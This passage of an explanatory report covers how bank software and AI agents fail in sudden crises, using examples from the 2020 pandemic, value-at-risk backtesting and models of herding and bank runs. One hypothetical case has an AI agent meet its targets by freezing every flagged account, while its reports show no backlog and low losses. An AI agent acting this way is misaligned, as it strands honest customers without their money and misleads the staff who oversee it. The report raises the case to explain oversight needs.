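# Automated banking systems in unprecedented crises, and when people should take over

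## What banks automate and what makes a crisis non-standard

Banks use software to approve loans, stop suspicious payments, manage cash and answer customers. An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends a banking decision using fixed rules, a statistical model or an AI agent (a newer kind of system that carries out several steps by itself). Finance adopted computers early. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues note in *Intelligent financial system* (2024) that the IBM 650, a 1954 computer, became popular partly because it made financial work more efficient.

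The case for automation is strong in ordinary times. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation paper from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, describes a large regional bank that uses models to monitor small-business borrowers for signs of trouble. In 2022 the models flagged over 95% of the loans that went bad, at least three months before the borrowers struggled to repay. This result comes from one bank in one year and doesn't include a count of false alarms, but it helps explain why banks rely on such models.

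Problems arise when conditions no longer resemble those the software was designed for. The bank may then have only minutes to decide whether to leave the system running, restrict it or pass its decisions to staff.

### The main decisions and the cost of an error

The table covers the decisions that matter most here. Money-laundering alerts flag transactions that may disguise the proceeds of crime. Cash management means keeping enough money in the right accounts to pay whatever falls due that day. The speeds are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the rules on reversal vary between countries and payment systems.

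| Decision | Usual speed | Can the bank undo it? | Who suffers from an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | Seconds for a card or small loan, days for a business loan | A refusal, yes, though perhaps too late for the applicant; a loan already paid out, hardly | Refused applicants, borrowers who cannot repay, the bank |
| Fraud alert | Under a second to a few seconds | A block, yes; a fraud that got through, often not | The customer at the till, the merchant, whoever bears the stolen sum |
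| Money-laundering alert | Seconds to raise, days or weeks to investigate | Mostly, but the customer may lose access to the account meanwhile | Innocent account holders, victims of the underlying crime |
| Payment release | Seconds for an instant payment, hours for a batch | Seldom without the recipient's cooperation | The payer, or a payee waiting for wages |
| Trading | Microseconds to minutes | Rarely; the bank can make the opposite trade at the new price | The bank, its clients, other traders if prices jump |
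| Cash management | Minutes to a day | In part, by borrowing or selling assets at a cost | The bank, and in a bad case its depositors |
| Customer service | Seconds | Usually, unless the customer has acted on a wrong answer | The customer |

A loan officer can review a business-loan file that the software got wrong, but nobody has time to review an instant payment before it goes out. Most of these decisions can also go wrong in two ways. A fraud filter can let a thief through or block an honest customer, and tightening it against thieves usually blocks more honest customers. Stopping all payments as a precaution also does harm, because it stops wages.

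### Fixed rules, trained models and AI agents

A fixed rule is an instruction that a person wrote, such as to block any card used in two distant countries within an hour. Aldasoro and colleagues describe early rule-based systems as easy to interpret but rigid, and say they needed much human supervision. They also link rule-based computer trading, despite its simplicity, to cascades and herding in the US stock market crash of 1987.

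A trained model learns its rule from data, without anyone writing it out. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), describes the usual method, in which a program receives past cases with their known outcomes and adjusts its internal settings until it reproduces those outcomes reliably.

Suppose a lender has records of 100,000 old loans. Each record holds what the lender knew on the day of the application (income, debts, earlier missed payments) and whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. The training program gives each item a weight, adds the weighted items into a score s, and turns the score into a probability of default with a formula such as p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). At first the weights are arbitrary, so the probabilities are useless. The program compares the probabilities with the actual outcomes, adjusts the weights slightly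 to reduce the error, and repeats this until the error stops falling. A new applicant with a score of −3.5 would then have an estimated default probability of about 2.9%.

People at the bank then have to choose a cut-off for the probability of default, p. If a good loan earns £400 and a bad one loses £7,600, lending is profitable on average only when (1 − p) × 400 is greater than p × 7,600, which means p must be below 5%. This applicant gets the loan because their probability of default is below that cut-off.

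The 2.9% means, roughly, that three in a hundred past borrowers with similar records defaulted. Larger models can have millions of weights and no formula that a loan officer could read, but they also use past cases to make new decisions. All these models depend on new cases behaving like the old ones. Distribution shift is a change from the training data, either in the cases a model receives or in how those cases relate to outcomes.

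An AI agent is a system built on a language model, which is software that learns from huge amounts of text to produce language. Staff give the agent a goal, and it works through the steps by itself, dividing the goal into tasks, querying databases or running other programs, checking the results and revising its plan.

Banks combine these techniques. In another of the Financial Stability Board's cases, a large international bank uses an agent to look for new fraud patterns and draft rules to catch them. Analysts approve each rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, so when a customer's card stops working, the cause may be a fixed rule that the agent drafted and an analyst approved.

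### What makes a crisis non-standard

A non-standard crisis is a sudden situation unlike those that a system's builders designed, trained or tested it for. Whether an event qualifies depends on the system as well as the event's size, so the same event may be non-standard for a bank's credit model and routine for its trading system. A severe recession can be standard for a credit model if its training data include one just as severe. An administrative change can also be non-standard. In 2020, British lenders let borrowers pause their mortgage payments for some months, which made a skipped instalment a much weaker sign of trouble than before. Suddenness matters because slow change leaves time to gather new data and retrain the model.

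Economic shocks change which borrowers can repay. In spring 2020 governments closed shops, restaurants and borders within weeks, and people with steady jobs and clean credit records lost their incomes at once. Models trained on data from the preceding years had no comparable examples to learn from.

In a bank run, depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to do so, and in a market shock, investors rush to sell. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology firms, tried to withdraw about $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day. A forecast of cash needs based on the bank's earlier withdrawals would not have predicted withdrawals this large.

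An outage or cyberattack may disrupt a bank's systems without changing how customers behave. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, some of them in banks. During such a failure, a sound credit or fraud model can be useless because its data do not arrive, and the staff who should take over from it may be unable to log in.

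Governments can also change the rules suddenly. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom placed sanctions on Russian banks, companies and individuals within days. A payment that was lawful at the start of the week could be illegal by the end, even if the sender, recipient and amount were the same. Banks can add names to a list quickly, but finding out which companies a listed person controls takes longer, and a system that only compares names will miss those companies.

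### How far adoption has gone

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 57% were at least piloting AI for fraud detection, 54% for credit risk modelling and 74% for customer support. For AI agents, 29% were running pilots and 23% had gone further, or 52% in all. Among fintechs, the younger technology-based firms, 57% were at least piloting agents, compared with 45% of traditional institutions, but the shares that had gone beyond pilots were close, at 25% and 23%. Firms volunteered for the survey and reported their own AI use, and more than a third had fewer than 50 employees, so the figures are a poor guide to any one large bank.

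British financial firms give AI agents little authority. In October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms treat customers, published a survey on AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86% of 196 firms used AI. Of the 105 that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

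The largest banks look just as cautious. In a Boston Consulting Group study of 26 banks whose failure could endanger the whole financial system, agents made up no more than a tenth of AI applications at 88% of the banks, the Polish site Infor.pl reports in *Agenci AI już pracują w bankach. Ludzie wciąż patrzą im na ręce*. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *Financial Times* reporting relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

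Bank executives expect this to change. The research firm FT Longitude surveyed 300 of them in June and July 2026. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports that 10% said their banks already used AI for autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale, while 76% expected to within five years. SAS and Microsoft, which sell AI products to banks, sponsored the work, so the forecast deserves some suspicion. The 10% is compatible with the British 2%, because trained models can decide autonomously without being agents. A kill switch lets a person halt or restrict an automated system at once. In the same survey, 42% of banks had not defined one for models that cross preset limits, according to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026).

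So agents mostly advise for now, but other software has been making decisions for years. In the 2024 British survey, 55% of AI uses already involved some automated decision-making, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024). Banks therefore already face the problem of what to do in a crisis, even without autonomous agents. The problem is also partly outside their control, because third parties supply 53% of the AI systems that British firms rate as highly material, according to Legal 500.

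### Human in the loop and human on the loop

In a human-in-the-loop system, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. Infor.pl reports that Lloyds Banking Group uses this approach for suspected debit-card fraud. A group of software agents analyses each case and recommends an outcome, and staff make the decision. Over 90 days, the agents supported work on more than 10,600 cases. The number of cases in which staff changed the recommendation fell by 30%. That figure alone doesn't show whether the recommendations improved or staff developed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

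With a human on the loop, the system acts alone while a person watches and can intervene. Banks have to work this way because they handle too many payments for people to review each one. If a reviewer needed 30 seconds for each payment, a million payments would take more than 8,300 hours, or a day's work for over a thousand people.

Regulators want people to check some automated decisions but accept that they only monitor others. Staff of the European Banking Authority, which writes rules for banks in the European Union, told Bloomberg that people should check AI credit assessments. For identity checks and fraud detection, which banks already automate heavily, one of them asked for "at least some minimum level of human on the loop", according to The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*. Hong Kong's securities regulator wants ways to monitor and intervene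 but does not require a person to approve every action, HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports. The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance would have people approve high-risk actions by AI agents, such as transactions above a set amount (TechCentral, 2026).

### When a person takes over

A hand-off is the planned transfer of a decision from an automated system to a person, or back. Suppose a bank's fraud filter starts to block ten times as many payments as usual. The bank has a trigger, a condition set in advance that starts a hand-off, which in this case is five times the normal rate of blocks. The duty manager responds to the alarm, checks a sample of the blocked payments, finds mostly honest customers and uses the kill switch to turn off the filter. Payments continue on a fallback, the simpler system or manual procedure that keeps a service going when the usual one stops. Here, the fallback is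 a few rules against large transfers to new recipients. If nobody had answered the alarm, the software would have entered a safe state, a condition it adopts automatically when no person can act in time, such as holding every payment above a certain sum.

On Saturday the filter runs again with deferral, a rule by which the system passes chosen cases to a person and handles the rest automatically. An analyst who releases a single payment that the filter blocked is making an override. Her managers may also lower the risk score of every payment to a disaster-relief fund and record their reasons. This is an expert adjustment, or overlay, because it changes the model's output for a whole group of cases. A loan officer at the same bank approves a loan to a restaurant that the credit model rejected, because she has spoken to the owner and knows that he has already switched to deliveries. She is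 using soft information, which is knowledge about a borrower that is hard to record as data.

Each of these steps takes time and staff, and relies on the person deciding better than the software would have. That is far from certain in an unprecedented crisis, because the analyst and the loan officer have no earlier case to go by either. When should a person take over from an automated system, and how can a bank make the handover work?

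## Why automated decisions go wrong when conditions change suddenly

Automated decisions go wrong in a sudden crisis for five main reasons. Customers behave differently, familiar data no longer mean what they did, and evidence of mistakes arrives months late. Models give definite answers even for cases unlike any in their training data, and software keeps applying rules that people wrote for ordinary times. The best-documented examples come from the 2020 pandemic. Banks run newer models today, but those are also trained on past data.

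### Customers behave differently

A fraud filter learns which features of a payment tend to go with theft. In March 2020, people who had always shopped in person started ordering online, from shops they had never used and at hours when they used to be at work. A filter trained on payments from 2019 could easily treat that combination as a sign of a stolen card, even though honest customers were now shopping this way.

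Suppose a bank's filter screens 100,000 payments a day, 100 of them fraudulent. It catches 90 of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the genuine payments. Then customers change their habits, and the share of genuine payments wrongly flagged rises to 3%.

| | Ordinary day | After habits change |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine payments | 99,900 | 99,900 |
| Genuine payments wrongly flagged | About 500 | About 3,000 |
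| Frauds caught | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Total alerts | About 590 | About 3,090 |
| Share of alerts that are fraud | 15% | 3% |
| Share of all payments classified correctly | 99.5% | 97.0% |

A manager who watched only the number of frauds caught and the overall accuracy would see little wrong, but the staff who check the alerts would notice the problem at once. If each alert takes ten minutes and staff work seven hours a day, the bank needs 14 people on an ordinary day and about 74 after the change. If it still has only 14, and they pick alerts at random, they check about 590 a day and find about 17 frauds instead of 90.

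The number of alerts rises so fast because genuine payments outnumber frauds by 999 to 1. Each extra percentage point of false alarms adds about a thousand alerts, regardless of what thieves do. The example also favors the filter by assuming that thieves keep their old methods while genuine customers change their behavior.

### Familiar data lose their meaning

Statisticians describe a model's cases with two quantities. Write x for what the bank knows about a case and y for the outcome. The probability of seeing a particular case with a particular outcome is then

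p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

where p(x) is how common such cases are and p(y | x) is how likely the outcome is for a case of that kind. The first can change while the second stays put. If more restaurant owners than usual apply for loans, but restaurant owners with given accounts repay as often as before, only p(x) has changed. The model may still be right about them, provided its training data held enough restaurants.

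A change in p(y | x) is worse, because something the model learned is no longer true. The fraud example involves both kinds of change, since a first online order becomes weaker evidence of theft once thousands of honest customers place one. Practitioners usually call a change in p(y | x) concept drift and the other kind data drift. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, a Bank of England article by Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), reports that both occurred during the pandemic.

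Payment holidays show how a change in p(y | x), the probability of an outcome given the model's inputs, can mislead a credit model. In spring 2020, the Dutch bank ABN AMRO offered more than 100,000 people and businesses an automatic deferral of their loan payments. Missed payments are among a credit model's most useful inputs, but borrowers with no payment due can't miss one, even if they are in financial trouble.

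Suppose 200 out of 10,000 borrowers are in financial trouble. Of these, 160 miss a payment, and so do 98 of the other 9,800, because they forgot or changed banks. That leaves 9,742 borrowers with clean records, of whom 40, or about 0.4%, are in trouble.

Now a recession puts 1,000 of the borrowers in trouble. Without payment holidays, 800 of them would miss a payment. The share of borrowers with clean records who were in trouble would be higher than before, but still only 2.2%. Suppose instead that 900 of the 1,000 take a payment holiday, and that the lender records each deferred instalment as paid on time. Of the remaining 100, 80 miss a payment. Now 920 borrowers with clean records are in trouble, which is 9.4% of all borrowers with clean records.

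Over the same period, the number of borrowers with a missed payment falls by about a third, from 258 to 170, while the number of people in trouble rises fivefold. Because the model uses missed payments to estimate risk, it would probably lower its estimate even though the risk has risen.

The default rate is a poor guide to whether the mix of borrowers has changed or the same kind of borrower has become more likely to default. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) compares lending data year by year with a 2015 baseline, and separates changes in borrowers' characteristics from changes in the default rate. This is a useful first step, but the default rate can rise simply because more people with heavy debts apply, even if every kind of borrower repays as reliably as before. In that case the model's estimates may still be accurate, and the bank only needs to expect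 more refusals. If the same kind of borrower now defaults more often, the estimates are wrong.

### Mistakes come to light months later

Lenders commonly count a loan as in default when a payment is 90 days late. A borrower who takes out a loan on 1 March and can't pay the first instalment on 1 April therefore appears in the records as a default on 30 June. With a three-month payment holiday, the first instalment falls due on 1 July and the default appears on 29 September.

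A lender that grants 2,000 such loans a month will have made about 8,000 by the end of June and 14,000 by the end of September, before the first default shows that the model was wrong in March. Nobody was careless, because the information needed to detect the error did not yet exist.

When a model wrongly refuses an applicant, the bank makes no loan and so never learns that the person would have repaid. Researchers have methods for guessing these missing outcomes from those of accepted applicants, but in a crisis the refused applicants may differ from the accepted ones in new ways.

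Some lenders train models on a proxy label for default, such as a payment 30 days late, because it is available sooner. But a payment holiday suppresses 30-day delays as thoroughly as 90-day ones. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) presents a method for such models that keeps the proxy's definition fixed and tests which kind of shift the evidence supports. It uses three standard types of model only for measurement. A lender could use the method to find out what has changed before choosing a remedy, but not to predict how the loans will turn out.

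Lenders also have to wait to find out how well a new model works. *CADENCE* (2026) describes a model that forecasts a business's next transactions, so that a lender can judge whether the business will have the cash to repay. Its developers tested it on past dates and on customers kept out of the training data, but they still regard results on newly arriving applications as the definitive test.

Banks discover errors in fraud detection sooner, but they learn about false alarms well before missed thefts. A customer whose card stops working at the till complains within minutes, while someone whose money has been stolen may not notice until the next statement.

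### Firm answers about unfamiliar cases

A formula may give a probability near 0% or 100% for a case about which there is no evidence, even though such an extreme probability looks as if it is based on a lot of evidence.

Suppose a fraud model uses only the number n of new people a customer has paid this week. Training produces the score s = −4 + 0.5n, which the model converts into a probability of fraud with the formula from the earlier loan example, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Nobody in the training data paid more than four new people in a week. For n = 4, the score is −2 and the probability is 12%. Then a flood hits, and in one week a volunteer sends money to 20 families she has never paid before. Her score is 6, and the model puts the probability of fraud at 99.8%.

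Nothing in the training data supports that number. The model fitted a line to customers with zero to four new payees and extended it to 20, and its formula doesn't account for how far a case lies from the training data. Models built from decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, fail differently. Their last question might be whether n is above three, so the volunteer would get the same probability as a customer with four new payees. That answer is more sensible here, but it also gives no sign that the case is new.

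The same problem affects software that produces text or amounts. A customer-service assistant built on a language model can answer a question about a relief scheme announced that morning fluently, but with the terms of an older scheme in its training text. CADENCE predicts the size of each future transaction as a single figure, without a range. The CADENCE paper lists ranges as future work, because a lender could then see how uncertain a cash-flow forecast is. But the ranges would also be estimated from past data, and may well be too narrow in a crisis.

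### Rules and goals followed to the letter

An automated system can make a harmful decision without predicting anything wrongly. Criminals move stolen money through accounts that suddenly receive many payments from strangers, so a bank might write a rule that freezes any account with more than 50 new senders in a day. After an earthquake, the rule freezes the account of a local charity collecting for survivors. The software followed the rule correctly, but the people who wrote it hadn't considered earthquakes.

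AI agents add a difficulty because they choose their own steps toward a goal. Suppose the bank with 3,090 fraud alerts a day gives an agent permission to close alerts and freeze accounts, and instructs it to clear all alerts by midnight and keep fraud losses low. On an ordinary day, the agent looks up each customer's history and releases most of the payments. When there are five times as many alerts and the databases are slow, it can meet both targets by freezing every flagged account. About 3,000 honest customers would lose access to their money each day, while the agent's reports would show no backlog and low losses.

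A person with the same instructions would probably stop and call someone, because she knows the bank also wants its customers to be able to buy food, even though nobody wrote that down. The agent's designers can add that condition once they think of it, but an unprecedented crisis is likely to involve a condition they haven't thought of. The case is hypothetical, since few banks give agents this much authority so far.

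### What British banks reported in August 2020

The Bank of England surveyed banks and insurers five months into the pandemic. Bholat and colleagues report that 32 firms volunteered answers: 17 British banks, nine foreign banks operating in Britain, and six insurers. The Bank left out the insurers' answers because too few insurers responded. The 26 banks held about 88% of all UK bank assets.

The Bank asked banks how Covid-19 had affected their existing machine-learning and data-science applications. Nine of the 26 banks (about 35%) reported a negative effect on model performance. Bholat and colleagues think the likely cause was the upheaval in economic conditions, including rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance (payment holidays and similar relief), which also forced banks to recalibrate older kinds of model.

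The banks also reported benefits. About 35% said the effect on technologies supporting remote work was positive, and a similar share had become more willing to take on machine-learning projects. Half thought machine learning and data science had become more important for their future operations, and none thought they had become less important. Some banks used machine learning to process applications for government-backed loans. The largest scheme, Bounce Back Loans, received more than 1.6 million applications between March and October 2020.

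That last success was limited to speeding up paperwork. The government guaranteed those loans in full, and lenders did not assess whether borrowers could repay. The software therefore did not have to predict who would default, which the pandemic had made so difficult.

The 35% figure has limits too. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) warns that the figures only separate small effects from large ones and don't show the effect on banks' finances. Some payment holidays were also still running in August 2020, so banks had few actual outcomes to check their credit models against. Some of the banks that reported no harm may not have been able to detect it yet.

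### Trading losses in March 2020

Trading gives a better measure of model error because the outcome is known the next day. Banks use value at risk, an estimate of how much they could lose on their trading positions. If a bank's one-day value at risk at the 99% level is £10 million, it should lose more than £10 million on only one trading day in a hundred. Staff backtest the model by comparing each day's estimate with the result. A day when the loss exceeds the estimate is called an exception, and an accurate model should produce two or three in a year of 250 trading days.

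Supervisors use the number of exceptions to set a bank's capital, the funding from shareholders that absorbs its losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *MAR99 Application guidance*, part of the international rules for banks, divides the results into three zones. Up to four exceptions in 250 days is green. Five to nine is yellow, because that many could come from bad luck or a bad model. Ten or more is red, because an accurate model would produce that many only about three times in 10,000. In the usual calculation, a bank multiplies its value at risk by 3 to find its required capital, but the multiplier rises to 3.4 for five exceptions and reaches 4 for ten.

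These odds hold only if each day is independent of the others. Even then, the test is slow to detect a moderately bad model. A model whose estimate fails on 2% of days, twice as often as it should, still has a 44% chance of ending the year in the green zone.

*Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) counted 57 exceptions at nine of the most important American banks in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 per bank. An exception is a day when a bank loses more than its value-at-risk estimate, and an accurate model would have produced 0.6 per bank. If the model had been accurate and the days independent, the odds of six or more exceptions in a quarter would have been about 1 in 26,000. The days were clearly not independent. *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023), a study of individual trading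 desks, found that exceptions in the previous ten business days helped predict further ones, more strongly in the crisis than in 2019, so the models adapted too slowly.

*Systemic US banks incurred 42 VAR breaches in Q1*, from the trade publication Risk.net, covered a slightly different group of American banks and reported eight exceptions at Wells Fargo, seven at JP Morgan and none at BNY Mellon. On some days the losses were more than four times the estimate. In Europe, BNP Paribas had nine exceptions in the quarter, more than in the entire global financial crisis, according to *BNP incurs nine VAR breaches in Q1*. The Swiss bank UBS had only three, according to finews.asia's *Credit Suisse Wins Breather Over Risk Spike*.

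Markets had moved further in a day than would have seemed possible from the models' historical data. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 12% on its worst day. From 2007 to 2009, it fell more than 6% on only 1% of days. Abboud and colleagues conclude that these conditions, not poor modelling, caused most of the exceptions. They caution, however, that banks tend to set their estimates high. This would have reduced the number of exceptions, so the underlying models may have been worse than the count suggests.

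A bank can also have an exception without losing money, because the backtest assumes that it keeps the previous day's positions unchanged. On the days with exceptions, the nine banks lost $6.3 billion on the positions they already held, but the largest banks' trading was profitable overall because they earned more on new trades during the day.

#### A capital rule written for bad models

The rising multiplier is itself a rule for ordinary times. It is meant to make banks with poor models hold more capital, and in a normal year a high count of exceptions does suggest a poor model. In March 2020 the count rose almost everywhere, and the rule would have raised capital requirements at many banks at once, just as companies and households needed credit. Risk.net reports in *Six VAR breaches at ABN Amro in Q1* that the Dutch bank had six exceptions and had to increase its multiplier from 3 to 3.5,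 and that its capital charge for trading rose by 57%. If the multiplier applied to the whole charge, it accounts for about 17 percentage points of that increase, and higher estimates of risk account for most of the rest.

The Basel rules partly allowed for this. They stated that "no value-at-risk model will be immune from this type of problem" when markets move in unexpected ways, and they told supervisors to use judgement in the yellow zone. In the red zone they required an automatic increase, with an exception for a major shift in how markets behave, but only in the most extraordinary circumstances.

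Supervisors overrode the rule within weeks:

- In Britain, the Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020), dated 30 March, let banks cancel out the higher multiplier by reducing another part of their capital requirement.
- In the euro area, the ECB (2020) announced similar relief on 16 April. It lowered the part of the multiplier that supervisors set themselves, to compensate for the part that rises with exceptions, and promised a review after six months.
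- In the United States, regulators first let banks keep the multiplier they had at the end of 2019. Later they struck out all exceptions between 6 and 27 March. Abboud and colleagues estimate that the first step spared banks $3.3 billion in extra capital, or 9% of the total that trading would otherwise have required.

While the temporary cap was in place, the American regulators collected data on what had caused each exception and examined the cases by hand before deciding how to treat them. Exceptions outside the three weeks in March mostly had ordinary causes, such as month-end changes in valuation, so those continued to count. European Union law similarly let supervisors exclude exceptions from 2020 and 2021 only if those exceptions did not result from faults in the bank's model, according to Better Regulation's copy of the legal text, *Article 500c Exclusion of overshootings from the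 calculation of the back-testing addend* (2020).

The problem recurred in April 2025, after US President Donald Trump announced new tariffs. BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank had two exceptions each, according to Risk.net's *BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April*, which describes the rise in exceptions as the sharpest since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The episode was much milder than March 2020, but five years of further work on the models had not prevented it.

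### How far retraining helps

If a model learned from the wrong period, engineers might try to fix the problem by retraining it more often or building a broader one trained on more kinds of crisis. Bruegel's *The impact of COVID-19 on artificial intelligence in banking* (2021), written by three Bank of England staff and a researcher at the think tank, suggests that banks may do something similar, using faster economic indicators and simulated conditions.

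The engineer is largely right about the fraud filter. Though overstretched, the team of 14 still checks 590 alerts a day, more than 4,000 a week, and nearly all of them come from honest customers with new habits. A model retrained on those cases would soon stop treating a first online order as suspicious. The bank would have to watch for thefts that the relaxed filter lets through, because it would take longer to learn of those.

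Value at risk offers a direct test because banks see the outcomes daily and can retrain their models every night. Abboud and colleagues simulated several simple models on a portfolio split equally between shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. An accurate model would have produced about 0.6 exceptions, which are days when losses exceed the model's estimate.

| Model | Exceptions, first quarter of 2020 |
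|---|---|
| Based on the range of past daily returns | 9 |
| Volatility model with settings from 2019 and week-old data | 11 |
| Volatility model with settings from 2019 and daily data | 9 |
| Volatility model with settings updated every two weeks | 6 |
| Volatility model with settings updated daily | 6 |

Updating removed a third of the exceptions, and fresh data removed a few more, so retraining was worth doing. But six exceptions remained, about ten times as many as an accurate model would produce, and updating every day did no better than updating every two weeks. These results come from one portfolio in one quarter, and a difference of two or three exceptions could be partly luck.

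The volatility model shows why updating left so many. It forecasts tomorrow's variance, a measure of how widely prices swing, from today's:

v(tomorrow) = c + a × (today's surprise)² + b × v(today)

Here, c, a and b are settings that the program estimates from about a year of daily data, and the surprise is the part of today's price change that the model did not predict. The estimate of a rose from 0.29 on 6 March 2020 to 0.39 by 28 March. After a surprise of 5%, the old setting adds about 7 to the variance and the new one about 10, so a model with the old setting would have reacted too weakly to each shock. The link between today's data and tomorrow's risk had changed, and the program could only detect this from days when its forecasts were already wrong. The two estimates of a are imprecise, so the change might be smaller than it looks, or even due to chance.

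Credit models face a harder version of this, because they don't get a new outcome every day. In the payment-holiday example, 920 borrowers in trouble have clean records. If the bank retrains its model in the summer of 2020, the new training data will show them as repaying their loans. Retraining would make the model worse, because it would learn that people who lost their income in the spring were good risks and would lend more to others like them. CADENCE has a similar weakness. Its developers say it needs periodic retraining, but it also inherits any drift in the separate system that labels its transactions, and retraining on bad labels reproduces their errors.

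Broader data can help with part of this. A lender that sees a customer's current account would notice within a month that the salary had stopped, even if a payment holiday hid the effect on the loan. But a monthly wage subsidy looks much like a salary, and an emergency loan can make a failing business look as if its sales had recovered. To work out how much these payments should count, the model needs data on past borrowers who received them and whether they repaid. In 2020 there was no such data, even from the 2008 financial crisis.

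Once the payment holidays end, the bank could set the proper weights by retraining the model on actual defaults. But the first defaults on loans granted in March appear on 29 September, and by then the lender in the earlier example has approved 14,000 loans.

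## When many banks' systems react at once

An automated system can do harm even when its decision is sound for the bank that uses it. If bond prices are falling and one bank sells some bonds to raise cash, that bank becomes safer and prices barely move. If every bank does the same, prices drop further and they all lose money.

Suppose ten banks each own £10 billion of the same bond, and each has software that sells a fifth of the holding whenever the price falls 5% in a day. Suppose also that every £1 billion of sales lowers the price by half a percent. A bank that sells alone lowers the price by 1%, which costs it £80 million on the £8 billion it keeps. If all ten sell, the price falls by 10% and each bank loses £800 million on what it keeps. That fall is large enough to trigger the rule again, even though testing each bank's software separately would reveal no error.

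### Profit on most days, survival on one

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, argues that banks try to make a profit on about 999 days in a thousand, and on the remaining day try to survive, even if that means accepting large losses. In *The one-in-a-thousand-day problem*, he bases these rough proportions on a database in which a typical rich country has a systemic banking crisis once every 43 years. A bank in survival mode stops lending, sells risky assets and moves its money into the safest asset available, which today means deposits at the central bank. This protects the bank but cuts off borrowers and lowers the value of other banks' assets.

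The goal of making as much profit as possible without going bankrupt can produce both kinds of behavior. On an ordinary day bankruptcy is remote, so the fear of it barely shows in the data. A model trained on ordinary days has therefore learned how other banks behave when none of them fears bankruptcy. Even value at risk, the estimate of trading losses that failed so often in March 2020, only describes the worst day in a hundred. Danielsson thinks such days are too common to reveal anything about a crisis.

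He also thinks regulation can make the problem worse. If supervisors tell all banks to measure risk the same way, a shock will lead all of them to sell at the same time, however prudent each one is.

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) applies this argument to AI. Banks buy data from the same few vendors, and only the largest can afford to develop advanced models. As a result, many banks will use similar software, which also acts faster than people. Danielsson and Uthemann expect this software to absorb small shocks and amplify large ones, which could make markets look calmer for years before a crisis. During those years, banks would come to trust the software on easy tasks and give it harder ones, including decisions for which no useful data exist.

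### The choice to run or stay

Danielsson and Uthemann support the argument with a model from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do. In the model, many investors, some of them people and some AI systems, must each decide whether to run (sell assets or withdraw money) or stay, without seeing each other's choices. A crisis follows if the share of investors who run is greater than θ, the share the financial system can withstand.

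An investor who stays pays c, such as the cost of financing a position, and receives b if there is no crisis. An investor who runs pays and receives nothing. With c at 4 and b at 10, staying earns a net 6 without a crisis and loses 4 in one, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of avoiding a crisis is at least 40%. Each withdrawal lowers that chance, which makes running more attractive to everyone else.

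Nobody knows θ exactly, but each investor has an estimate. Consider an investor whose estimate leaves her undecided. She can't tell whether the others are more optimistic or more pessimistic than she is, so any share of them running, from none to all, seems equally likely to her. The chance that this share is below θ is then θ itself. Her expected gain from staying is 10θ − 4, which is zero when θ is 0.4. In general, the threshold is

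θ* = c/b

A system that could withstand 41% of investors running will therefore hold, but one that could withstand only 39% will collapse, even though it would have survived if everyone had stayed.

AI changes this picture in three ways:

- **Better information.** More precise estimates don't move the threshold, but they make behavior near it all or nothing. With vague estimates, some investors flee a sound system and others stay in a failing one. With precise estimates, nearly all of them do the same thing.
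- **Shared information.** If investors rely mainly on the same public data, there may no longer be a single threshold. Everyone staying and everyone running can both be stable outcomes, and a false rumor could tip the system from one to the other.
- **Speed.** People who try to run may be too slow to get their money out. If they succeed with probability p, AI systems always succeed, and a share μ of investors are AI systems, the threshold becomes θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

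The part in square brackets is the share of attempted withdrawals that succeed if everyone runs. With c/b at 0.4 and p at 0.5, the threshold is 0.20 when all investors are people, 0.30 when half are AI systems and 0.40 when all are. A financial system that could withstand 25% of investors running would be safe in the first case and collapse in the other two.

The model is purely theoretical and uses no data. It also doesn't represent how long a crisis takes, because each investor decides once and speed appears only as a better chance of getting out. The equations therefore don't show that a crisis that once took days would take minutes, though Danielsson and Uthemann make a reasonable case for this in words. The formula also implies that AI adds little danger where people are already fast, since the threshold is c/b when p is 1, regardless of how many investors are AI systems.

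The first mechanism may be weaker in unprecedented crises, where Danielsson and Uthemann concede that AI may not keep its advantage in reading the data. But if many AI systems make the same mistake, they could all run from a sound financial system.

### What the central bank's response changes

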